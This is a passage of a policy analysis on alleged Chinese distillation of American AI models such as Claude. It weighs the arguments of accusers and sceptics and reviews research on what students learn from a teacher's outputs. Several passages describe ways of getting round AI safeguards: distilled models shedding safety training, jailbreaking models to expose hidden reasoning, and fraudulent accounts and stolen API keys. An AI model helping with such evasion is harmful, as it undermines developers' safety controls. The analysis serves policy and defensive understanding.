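The Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington think tank, describes the whole path from reseller to American model to student model to state system in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It cautions that this is a general mechanism and "not a traced chain for every model". For the chain to be complete, distillation must have made the model better at a military task, most plausibly hacking. Anthropic's February report doesn't list hacking among the skills the labs wanted, but it does list coding, and a model that writes software well is likely to be better at hacking it.

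Anthropic also says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain its safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Kratsios wrote in the April memorandum, which ASIS International quotes, that distillation allows foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols".

Anthropic's wording is closer to how distillation works. A student model learns from the teacher's answers, including any refusals among them, and its developer decides which safeguards to add. It doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards and then have them removed. The danger therefore depends partly on what the Chinese developer does, and on whether it publishes the weights, which lets users remove the safeguards. The student must also acquire dangerous abilities, and a well-guarded teacher should refuse the most dangerous questions. But a student might still become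 dangerous by learning general scientific or coding skills from harmless answers.

Wildeford and Bearman describe a further harm that could occur without Chinese misuse. Several AI companies decide whether to release a model by its "marginal risk", or how much danger it adds to what is already available. A capable but poorly guarded Chinese model raises that baseline, so an American company can justify a riskier release of its own. Distillation would cause this harm if it made the Chinese model more capable and American companies loosened their standards in response.

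### If AI speeds up AI research

Even a small gain from distillation might grow, because AI labs use coding agents to write software, prepare training data and run experiments for the next model. A lab that distils coding skill therefore improves its research tools as well as its product. Wildeford and Bearman argue that a country that narrows the gap through distillation enters the cycle of AI improving AI "from a stronger starting position" than it would have reached on its own. CNAS adds that MiniMax already credits its M2.7 model with helping in its own training.

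This is the most serious part of the case, but it is easy to overstate. Suppose a lab's ability, A, improves at a rate that depends only on how good its current model is, so that dA/dt = f(A). A lab that starts behind then follows the same path as the leader, only later. If distillation saves it two months once, it stays two months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

Saving two months of development now closes a larger gap in ability than it used to, because frontier models are improving faster. IAPS reports a British government assessment that frontier capabilities double every four months, instead of every eight as they did before. A lab two months behind had about 84% of the leader's ability at the old pace and has about 71% at the new one.

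The saving itself would grow only if Chinese labs distilled each new generation of American models, or if distillation permanently raised their rate of progress. CNAS expects them to keep distilling and says that each generation lets them "lock in gains". But Kratsios argued, according to Axios, that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as methods of detecting and blocking distillation improve. A lab also needs computing power to run its research agents and test their ideas. If Anthropic is right that Chinese labs are badly short of it, better agents will help them less than they would help an American lab.

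Some of this harm doesn't come from distillation. In *2028*, Anthropic also accuses Chinese labs of using American models directly as research tools, as MiniMax allegedly did with Claude Code. To prevent that, a company has to keep the lab off its service, because a defence that only made Claude's answers less useful for training would leave Claude just as useful for programming.

### Prompts in the hands of resellers

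CNAS makes a secondary claim about spying through the resellers, or "transfer stations", that Chinese customers use to reach American models. A House committee found that large resellers, including CloseAI and BianXie AI, send traffic over networks run by China Telecom and China Unicom. In 2021 and 2022, American regulators cited national security in revoking both carriers' authority to operate in the United States. Since Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the security services, CNAS concludes that the prompts and answers reach "entities answerable to the CCP".

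The carriers are a reasonable concern. *Stranger Pings* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, found that they remained deeply embedded in American internet infrastructure even after losing their licences. But internet services normally encrypt their traffic, so a carrier can usually see where a message is going without being able to read it. Prompts are more exposed at the reseller. One that forwards requests can read them, as CNAS notes, and the Chinese authorities could order it to hand them over.

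It is also unclear what the Chinese authorities would learn about the United States. The resellers' customers are mainly Chinese developers and researchers, so the prompts would mostly reveal information about Chinese users to their own government. The risk would be more serious if Americans or people in allied countries were sending sensitive material through the same services to save money. Even then, the harm would come from using an untrustworthy reseller, whether or not anyone trained a model on the answers.

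### What the firms' conduct shows

CNAS infers that distillation helps Chinese labs from their behaviour, which "would be a remarkable strategic error" if distillation didn't help. It adds that China has few firms like the American companies Scale AI and Mechanize, which sell expert-written data and practice environments for reinforcement learning, so Chinese labs may depend on American models for such material. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that distillation lets labs avoid investing in their own data pipelines.

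The labs' behaviour is weaker evidence of distillation's value if distillation is cheap, and it may be. The 150 billion to 400 billion tokens in Lambert's estimate would cost the three companies about $2 million to $6 million in total at Claude Sonnet 4.5's list price of $15 per million output tokens. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the labs saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. CNAS itself puts the cost of a leading training run at hundreds of millions of dollars. A manager with that budget might well spend $2 million to save a few weeks of data preparation, or just to keep up with a competitor that was doing the same.

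IAPS argues that the labs broke the rules because the expected consequences were "trivial relative to the value of the extracted capabilities", and that only real penalties will stop them. This is a sensible argument for penalties, but if the consequences were that small, the labs' willingness to risk them is weak evidence that distillation benefits them greatly.

CNAS also argues from the volume of tokens, but it overstates the case. It says that even divided among the three labs, the tokens would exceed by orders of magnitude the estimated 6.4 billion that DeepSeek used in R1's supervised fine-tuning. The labs' shares were far from equal, however, and while the comparison holds for MiniMax, DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, they contained between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's fine-tuning set.

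The labs' persistence under threat of sanctions is better evidence of distillation's value than their spending. If Anthropic's dates are right, Alibaba's campaign began the day before the April memorandum and continued for six weeks after it, while sanctions were being openly discussed. A company with large businesses abroad would probably not risk sanctions for something it thought worthless, although Alibaba may have judged that they would never come. Either way, its conduct shows what distillation is worth to the company, and a better coding product could repay Alibaba many times over without changing the balance of power between China and the United States.

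### Acting before the evidence is complete

CNAS responds to such doubts by arguing that policymakers "cannot wait for complete information to act". The direct experiment would be prohibitively expensive, and its result might soon be out of date because the labs keep changing their methods. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. CNAS says that Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding tests than on abstract puzzles, which might mean that their developers distilled coding skill or that they focused their limited resources on the skills customers pay for.

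Governments can reasonably take some action before they have proof of the threat. They often act on incomplete intelligence, and delay does more harm if AI is about to speed up its own development. How much evidence they need depends on what they propose to do. CNAS wants regulators to assure AI companies that sharing warning signs of distillation won't breach competition law, and even a modest threat would justify that. Sanctions that cut off major Chinese companies need a stronger case because Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as Just Security warns. CNAS and Just Security both recommend escalating in stages, which partly addresses this problem.

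IAPS takes the precautionary argument further and calls for a response to distillation attacks "regardless of their current efficacy", because they amount to large-scale theft of intellectual property and could do harm later. If distillation turned out to add very little, it would pose little threat to national security now, and the case for treating it as a threat would depend on the harm it might do in the future.

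## The case that the threat is overstated

Most of the critics accept that Chinese labs distil American models, and some want it stopped. Nathan Lambert warns against a hasty crackdown in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, but also says the American lead depends partly on stopping Chinese labs from jailbreaking American models, which means tricking the models into revealing what their makers tried to hide.

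The critics have two separate complaints. Lambert and Kevin Xu, an investor who writes a different newsletter, Interconnected, think distillation gives Chinese labs less than the accusers claim. Helen Toner and Bahrad Sokhansanj worry more that the way Washington describes the problem could lead it to neglect worse threats or pass harmful laws.

### What a lab still has to build

Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged" in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his Interconnects response to Anthropic's February report. A lab with no training pipeline for a skill can improve enormously by collecting a frontier model's answers in that area. But he says most distillation is duller work, such as using a model to clean and refine data the lab already has.

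He therefore draws very different conclusions from Anthropic's figures for each lab. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges barely an experiment and expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. He thinks the far larger MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. His own team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens, and he thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable. He still doubts that distillation is crucial to these labs, partly because training on a good model's answers sometimes makes another model worse.

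Reinforcement learning limits what a teacher model can supply, because it works by making the student model's own successful steps more likely. Another model's solutions can't replace the student's attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing. A lab therefore needs its own chips, a large stock of practice problems, and software that can run and check huge numbers of attempts. Lambert thinks Chinese labs' published research shows they have built excellent systems for this.

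Distillation helps most at the start of this process. A model that never solves a problem earns no reward and learns nothing, so a few worked examples from a teacher can help it solve its first ones. But a lab can manage without them. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked examples, though its reasoning was messier. A lab can also let its model try each problem many times, keep the correct attempts and fine-tune on those.

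CNAS accepts that the student model must make its own attempts at problems but thinks a better start continues to help during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on good examples, a model can solve more of the problems it is given, so it learns from harder ones. Training without a teacher model also takes more computing power, which Chinese labs lack. Lambert concedes this point when he calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" and says that getting into a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

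In *How distillation is used today*, written after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Lambert argued that distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now supplies more of a model's final performance. He said a first batch of frontier answers is still very useful in a new domain, and gave the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. But the lab still has "A TON of work" to do after that batch.

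He also doubts that Chinese labs gain much by using the strongest American models to grade attempts, because those models cost too much and their grades are unreliable. The strongest model is also not always the best teacher. The OpenThoughts and Olmo teams struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and a smaller model often worked best. If that holds for Chinese labs, losing access to the newest Claude would hurt them less than its test scores suggest.

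Lambert has trained models of this kind, so his account deserves weight. But he doesn't put a number on the gain, and an outside estimate is higher than his tone implies. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI considered labs with a tenth of their rivals' computing power and guessed, from evidence it called patchy, that distillation narrows this gap by "several times" without closing it.

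### Replacing the teacher

Xu sees distillation as a way to get data. He visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, including the three that Anthropic accused in February. Like CNAS, he found China's data industry weak. One team told him it had tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality too poor to be worth the time.

CNAS infers that China depends on American models, but Xu thinks China could fix the problem fairly easily, because selling data has low margins and few barriers to entry, and is much easier than building the machines that make advanced chips. He expects that a permanent end to distillation would be "a temporary setback for some labs".

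Chinese labs may already get some expert data without distillation. A researcher in Beijing told Grace Shao, who interviewed Lambert for *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, that American labs pay tens of millions of dollars for exclusive use of specialist datasets. The researcher said Chinese labs wait two or three months for the exclusivity to end, then buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. This is one researcher's account, but if true, it would help explain why Chinese models consistently trail American ones by a few months, a gap Mahmood attributes to distillation.

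Human experts won't be an affordable substitute for distillation in every field. In the same interview, Lambert said he didn't expect Chinese labs to pay for data on legal, medical and financial work, where experts charge hundreds of dollars an hour. A lab can more easily do without a teacher model in mathematics and coding, because software can check many of the answers and the lab's own model can learn from the ones it gets right.

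Open-weight models are another substitute. Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are "in large part distilled" from Chinese open-weight ones, and a Chinese lab could distill from the same models without using fake accounts. But it couldn't get a skill from them that only closed American models have. Some of them may also have been trained on Claude's outputs, in which case the lab would still depend indirectly on illicit distillation.

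A bigger problem for Xu's account is that Anthropic has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi of distilling its models. Xu had argued that independent labs such as DeepSeek and MiniMax distil because they are desperate for data, while labs inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Xiaomi's MiMo, can use data from the rest of the business. He noted that Anthropic had not caught any labs in the second group. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation.

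A large company may get more out of distillation because it has so much data. ClawBeat reports that some labs fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude. Lambert says good prompts are often the hardest part of a fine-tuning set to obtain. A company with millions of users already has the prompts and needs only better answers.

Anthropic's new defenses against distillation may have begun to test Xu's prediction. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that they have cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. If Xu is right, the affected labs should slow down for a while and then recover. The results won't be clear for some time, because the labs can still train on answers they collected earlier and can turn to other American models.

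Anthropic's success, if it lasts, also weakens the claim that American companies can't stop distillation by themselves. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that technology could solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). But in February, Lambert thought that blocking distillation completely was almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would do far more.

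### How much a temporary setback matters

Xu doesn't say how long he expects the setback to last, and even a temporary one could be important if the race is close. On his *Interconnects* podcast in December 2026, Lambert put Chinese open-weight models about four to six months behind the best closed ones. If losing access to American models delayed Chinese labs by two months, their lag would grow by a third to a half.

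The delay could also recur. Lambert himself says distillation helps most when a lab enters a new domain, and American labs keep opening new ones. A Chinese lab without access to their models would lose time in each new domain until it had a good data supply of its own. Epoch AI adds that a lab that has caught up can overtake the leaders more easily later.

In *The distillation panic*, Lambert relays a further argument from Xu for tolerating some distillation. If Chinese labs are "addicted" to distillation, they will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead, and cutting them off might make them stronger rivals in the long run. Critics of chip controls make a similar argument about China's chip industry.

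This argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the sceptics' case. If Chinese labs already do most of the difficult work themselves, distillation isn't stopping them from learning how to do it, though it may be stopping them from learning to produce good data. Xu also says a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, but Lambert disagrees. He points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, and he believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from Opus.

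### Other ways to lose secrets

Toner told senators that distillation "clearly provides a boost" but that several other factors are "at least as important". One legitimate factor, she said, is that Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative". Other factors are illegitimate, and she fears that focusing too narrowly on distillation could draw attention away from them.

She divides the assets an AI company needs to protect into models, algorithms, training data and hardware. Distillation mainly concerns the training data. An algorithmic secret might be a single sentence in an internal message, which an employee can remember and take to a new employer.

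Toner gave three recent examples of such losses. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, became the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage. He had taken confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs.

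These cases show that AI companies are vulnerable, but they don't show that Chinese labs have gained more from such thefts than from distillation. None of the three involved stolen weights, and Toner connects only Ding's case to China. Her ranking is more convincing as a judgement of how much damage each kind of loss could do. Stolen weights would be worse than any distillation campaign, but distillation is what American companies say is already happening on a huge scale.

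Governments can sometimes address several of these threats at once. Toner favours measures that do so, such as sharing intelligence about attackers and helping companies monitor misuse of their models. CNAS also recommends sharing intelligence. Toner's warning about diverted effort applies more to costly measures aimed only at distillation, and to companies' security teams, whose time is limited.

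### Measuring the contribution first

Sokhansanj thinks stronger restrictions should wait until somebody has measured what distillation contributes. He suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, investigate whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities and whether existing open-weight models could give the same help. Until then, he supports action against fraudulent access, and he would accept stronger measures if the research found a serious danger.

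CNAS says a full measurement would need the Chinese labs' own models and data, but researchers could answer Sokhansanj's question about open-weight models without them. They could train copies of the same open model on answers from either Claude or an open-weight teacher, then compare the results. A small experiment might not predict what happens in a frontier lab, but it would test the claim that an open-weight teacher can replace Claude.

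Sokhansanj's own evidence that distillation may matter little is weaker. He notes that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet its models are among China's most powerful. But OpenAI and the US agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling other American models too.

The accusers have more evidence that copying happened than that it helped. SCSP, which treats distillation as a serious problem, acknowledges that the narrowing of China's gap with the US doesn't prove that distillation caused it. AI researchers raised the lack of evidence again in July over Kimi K3 (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

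### The word "attack"

Lambert calls "distillation attacks" a "horrible term" because it ties an ordinary research method to crime. He would call the Chinese labs' conduct jailbreaking or abuse, because the way they get the answers makes it wrong. He told Shao he is "not very sympathetic to Anthropic" if a lab pays for Claude, uses it normally and trains a competing model on the answers. He said the biggest unknown was how many Chinese labs do that and how many try to break into hidden reasoning.

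That distinction leaves out the false accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese lab can't become an ordinary customer without disguising itself. ClawBeat also mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, which go well beyond breaking a company's terms.

A broad definition of distillation would be hard to apply. Lambert describes a developer who uses GPT to write examples for training a small model that converts PDFs into clean text. The developer then uses the small model to prepare a large dataset for training a new model. Lambert asks whether the final model is "distilled from GPT". A law that counted it as distilled could cover much ordinary AI research.

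He most fears that Congress or the administration will make Chinese open-weight models too risky to use in the United States, even without banning them. American academics and small companies rely on these models, and he estimates that replacements would take at least six months to develop and win users. Chinese labs would probably keep distilling anyway, so the restrictions could hurt Americans more.

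Lambert is predicting how lawmakers will behave, and so far the main accusers have been more careful than he fears. Anthropic, CNAS and the White House all say that distillation has legitimate uses. But headlines and political speeches often leave this out, and a law with a loose definition could do the damage he describes whatever its sponsors intended.

A Chinese commentator in Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("The founders of China's AI models are politically stupid", 2026) accuses Anthropic of grouping three different things under "distillation attack": breaking an API contract, creating fraudulent accounts, and secretly forwarding users' requests to Claude. The last mainly wrongs the users, who may not know that a foreign company is receiving their data. He thinks Anthropic grouped the three to persuade Congress to outlaw training on model outputs, though he also blames the Chinese founders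 for failing to see the political risk.

### Double standards and self-interest

American AI companies trained their models on other people's work, often without asking, and now object when others train on theirs. Fortune made this point with a joke, "How the turn tables", in the headline of Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026). Sokhansanj thinks it would be unfair to give AI developers new rights to stop others from learning from their models when the developers themselves have drawn on open-source software, published research and "the commons of human knowledge".

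Other American companies besides Thinking Machines also build on Chinese open models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers doing so, and Lambert cites the coding tool Cursor, which adopted a Kimi model. However, developers don't need false accounts to build on open models.

The accusers also have money at stake. Chinese models undercut American ones on price, so Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit if the government restricted the Chinese models. Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), published by China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder." Writing from Fudan University presents the dispute as an extension of older American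 complaints about intellectual-property theft and a step toward export controls and sanctions on models and algorithms.

These objections are good reasons to doubt claims that depend on the companies' word, such as how many exchanges they counted and how much the Chinese labs gained. They don't settle whether the threat is real. If distillation helped a Chinese lab build a model that could hack into American power stations, the danger would be the same regardless of how Anthropic had treated authors or how much it stood to earn from a ban. Fairness matters more in deciding what legal rights AI companies should have over their models' outputs.

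The sceptics have interests of their own. Lambert helped build Olmo, which was trained on outputs from both open and closed models, and he lists a "vibrant and diverse" open-model ecosystem among his goals.

Lambert set out those goals in mid-2026 on *Interconnects*, after leaving the Allen Institute. A crackdown on distillation would threaten the kind of research he has spent years promoting. Xu is a technology investor, and both men get some of their information through access to Chinese labs. Lambert says those labs want to look good to Western audiences and had communications staff in the room when he visited.

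Readers can check some of the sceptics' claims because DeepSeek and the Allen Institute have published how they trained their models, including how much training remains after a model has learned to imitate another model's answers. Lambert's judgement that the accused labs gained little is harder to check, because he hasn't seen their training data either.

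## How much ability a model gains from another model's answers

Nobody outside the accused labs can measure what those labs gained from Claude or GPT, but researchers have run many experiments in which they knew the teacher, the student and the training data. The results vary a lot. Distillation can make a weak model good at mathematics for very little money, but it can also make a model worse.

### Copying probabilities and copying words

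A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picking one, and repeating. In classic distillation, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Training adjusts the student to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{classic}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m}\sum_{v\in V} P_T(v\mid q, w_{<t})\,\log P_S(v\mid q, w_{<t})$$

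This is the loss for a single response, and training adds it up over all responses. $q$ is the question, $m$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $w_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$. $V$ is the vocabulary and $v$ is one token in it. $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities that $v$ comes next. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same at every position.

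A customer using an API normally gets only the words. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the loss for this case:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P_S(w_t\mid q, w_{<t})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token that the teacher wrote at position $t$. The formula no longer includes the teacher's probabilities, so training raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's tokens.

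Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 60% chance of being "so", 30% "therefore" and 10% "hence". In classic distillation, the student gets all three probabilities. A student trained on text sees only one word, perhaps "therefore", and needs many similar sentences to learn the probabilities. If the teacher picks words according to these probabilities, both methods push the student in the same direction on average, but learning from text is slower and noisier.

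This is a reason to doubt one common dismissal of the accusations. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), a survey of the research, compares using API text to copying homework and calls it technically almost unrelated to classic distillation, but the two methods are more closely related than that.

The survey is more persuasive about a newer method, on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts a problem and the teacher scores the attempt token by token. According to the survey, Alibaba's Qwen team scored 74.4% on a mathematics competition this way, against 55.0% with ordinary distillation, using about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning needs. Scoring every token normally requires the teacher's probabilities, so a Chinese lab can use this method with its own models or open-weight ones but would struggle to use it with Claude. The survey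 mentions a Microsoft method that tries to work without those probabilities.

### Why labs want the reasoning

A student model trained on a teacher model's text learns only from what that text contains. If the text gives only the final answer to a mathematics problem, which may be a single number, the student gets almost no guidance on how to reach it. The working may run to thousands of tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's mathematics examples for fine-tuning R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that data without the reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on.

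Ma and colleagues tested the value of the teacher's reasoning by having a second model rewrite its traces. The text stayed coherent and the final answers stayed correct, but the steps made poor training material. This cut the students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, and stronger students lost more than weaker ones. The figure is a best case from researchers developing a defence, but it shows that traces with correct answers can still harm the students trained on them.

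Shortening the teacher's reasoning also lowers the student's accuracy somewhat. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers of the same size, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. The teachers were almost equally accurate, at 58.98% and 58.92%, but switching to the brief one lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%. American providers often show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace, and this result suggests that a summary is less useful to a distiller. However, the loss was only about two points, and the student learned from the teacher's preferences for individual tokens, which an API customer doesn't see.

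A student model can also learn something from ordinary answers. In *MapSteal*, Li, Zhang and Dong (2026) fine-tuned three small Qwen models on about 500 questions and answers from GPT-4.1, with short explanations. The middle-sized model, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 56.6% to 62.3% on one medical test and from 80.6% to 83.2% on one cybersecurity test. It gained an average of 2.6 points over six tests in the two fields.

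That is a decent gain from 500 answers, but it depended on which questions were asked. When Li and colleagues used an older method to choose the questions, again with 500 answers, the smallest model got worse on four of the six tests.

### The failed imitations of 2023

Sceptics often cite an older paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The training sets ranged from 300,000 to 150 million tokens. Most of the material was conversations that users had posted online.

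The imitators learned to sound like ChatGPT, with confident and well-organised answers, but not to get the facts right. On standard tests of knowledge and coding, they did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. Yet when about 70 paid raters compared answers from the best imitator with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, they judged roughly 70% of the imitator's answers to be as good or better.

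Narrow imitation worked much better. When the researchers trained a model on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one type of factual question, it improved a lot on that type and quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy. They concluded that closing the gap in general ability would take either a far better base model or an enormous and varied set of answers, closer in size to a pre-training set.

Today's Chinese labs may have both. Their base models are far better than those of 2023, and if Anthropic's counts are right, MiniMax collected hundreds of times as many tokens as the largest set in that study. The imitating models in the study also learned from chat answers, because no company was yet selling a model that wrote long reasoning traces. The study therefore provides little evidence of what MiniMax could get from Claude, though it is still a good warning against judging a distilled model by how much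 it sounds like its teacher.

### What small models learned from R1

DeepSeek ran a much more successful experiment with R1 as the teacher. It fine-tuned six open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek kept only correct solutions. For comparison, it also trained one of the same base models, with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps.

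| Model | Training | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Easier mathematics (MATH-500) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion parameters | The teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Distillation | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
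| Qwen, 7 billion | Distillation | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Distillation | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The gains are large even for the smallest student, which has well under 1% of R1's parameters but scored 28.9% on competition mathematics, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. At 32 billion parameters, a distilled model beat one trained directly with reinforcement learning on every test, by nearly 26 percentage points in competition mathematics and 17 in coding.

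The student models were trained on written text, which is what an API customer would get. Epoch AI states in a footnote that the students had access to R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on samples. The experiment is therefore a better guide to illicit distillation than Epoch AI implies, though it still differs in a big way because the students were trained on R1's complete reasoning.

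Accusers can reasonably cite this experiment as proof that distillation can transfer a lot of ability cheaply. It is weaker evidence about how much a leading Chinese lab would gain, because DeepSeek was passing skills to models too small to discover them easily, while Moonshot and MiniMax are trying to improve very large models that already reason well. DeepSeek had already built the teacher, R1, which was about twenty times the size of the largest Qwen student, and none of the students caught up with it. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing abilities may still take better base models and more reinforcement learning.

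Distillation doesn't always beat direct reinforcement learning either. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it did worse even when the student models saw only the teacher's correct answers.

Imitating another model's answers may also teach skills that transfer poorly to new tasks. The survey of research on Chinese companies cites a 2025 study in which researchers trained models by imitation or by reinforcement learning, then changed the tasks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the unfamiliar versions by 3.5% to 11%, while imitation lowered it by as much as 79.5%. The study examined imitation in general, and labs usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which should recover some of the lost performance.

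To make Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on other models' reasoning, then continued with preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The improved version, Olmo 3.1, scored 78.1% on the 2025 mathematics competition, against 56.3% for the R1-distilled Qwen of the same size, but scored lower on graduate-level science, at 57.5% against 61.8%. The two also had different base models and training data, so we can't tell from the scores how much the later stages added.

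### How a few examples get reinforcement learning started

Reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts because it works by comparing them with one another. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model attempt each question 16 times and gave each attempt a reward, $R_i$, mainly for a correct answer. It then calculated each attempt's advantage, $A_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}$$

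The mean is the average reward for the 16 attempts, and the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The method assumes that a very recent version of the student wrote the attempts. Claude may write a solution that the student would almost never produce, so adding it to the group would distort the calculation.

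If all 16 attempts fail in the same way, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. That chance is about 1.6% when $p$ is 0.1% and about 56% when $p$ is 5%.

DeepSeek used 32 questions in each training step. At a 0.1% success rate, the model could learn from an average of half a question per step, compared with about 18 at a 5% rate. A modest set of worked examples that raised the success rate from 0.1% to 5% would therefore make early training about 35 times as productive, even if the examples did nothing else. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the actual change would not match this figure exactly.

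Both camps can accept this mechanism, but they disagree about how much computation the first step takes for a lab that has no teacher. Such a lab can have its own model try each problem many times and keep the correct solutions. At a 0.1% success rate, the model would need about 1,000 attempts per correct solution, or 5 million tokens if each attempt takes 5,000. Collecting 10,000 solutions would then take 50 billion tokens. A teacher that solved every problem on the first try would need 50 million tokens, which would cost $750 at Claude Sonnet 4.5's list price. However, the lab's own model would improve after the first round, so the number of tokens needed per solution would fall quickly.

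In competition mathematics, the first step was cheap. R1-Zero's base model scored 15.6% on the 2024 test, far above the level at which learning stalls, and reinforcement learning raised that to 77.9% without any starting examples. DeepSeek says this took about 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at rental prices. The finished R1, which was given starting examples, scored only two points higher.

Those starting examples also came mostly from DeepSeek's own models. DeepSeek says it took solutions that R1-Zero had written, kept the correct ones, and had people and its V3 model make them more readable. A first model fine-tuned on a few thousand of these examples followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored much lower in competition mathematics, at 59.0%. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples, and later training reversed it.

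The $202,000 excludes the cost of the base model (V3), the failed experiments and the researchers' pay. DeepSeek says V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. It denies deliberately adding such material in the last part of pre-training.

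DeepSeek ran another test that makes this explanation less likely. It applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on the competition, against 7.9% for Alibaba's ordinary version. Alibaba's model can't have picked up reasoning traces from a released reasoning model, because there were none yet. But other small models that DeepSeek tried didn't improve at all, which fits the idea that a weak starting point makes the first step hard.

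The first step probably takes far more work for long tasks that involve software tools. A program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly, but testing a change to a large piece of software takes much longer. DeepSeek says this is why it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1, and why R1 improved so little on V3 in that area. The survey describes how Moonshot built its own training data for such tasks, using simulated tools, simulated users and a model that picked out the successful attempts. So a Chinese lab can do this without Claude, but a few million records of Claude doing such tasks would save it a lot of work. Anthropic says that MiniMax and Moonshot sought this kind of material.

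### Using a frontier model to grade attempts

A teacher might also help during reinforcement learning by grading the student's attempts. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued that distillation is becoming more important as labs do more reinforcement learning. He also thinks the US should forbid companies to ban distillation in their terms of service, so he isn't an ally of the accusers. Lambert and Brand discuss his argument in *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, and Lambert flatly rejects it.

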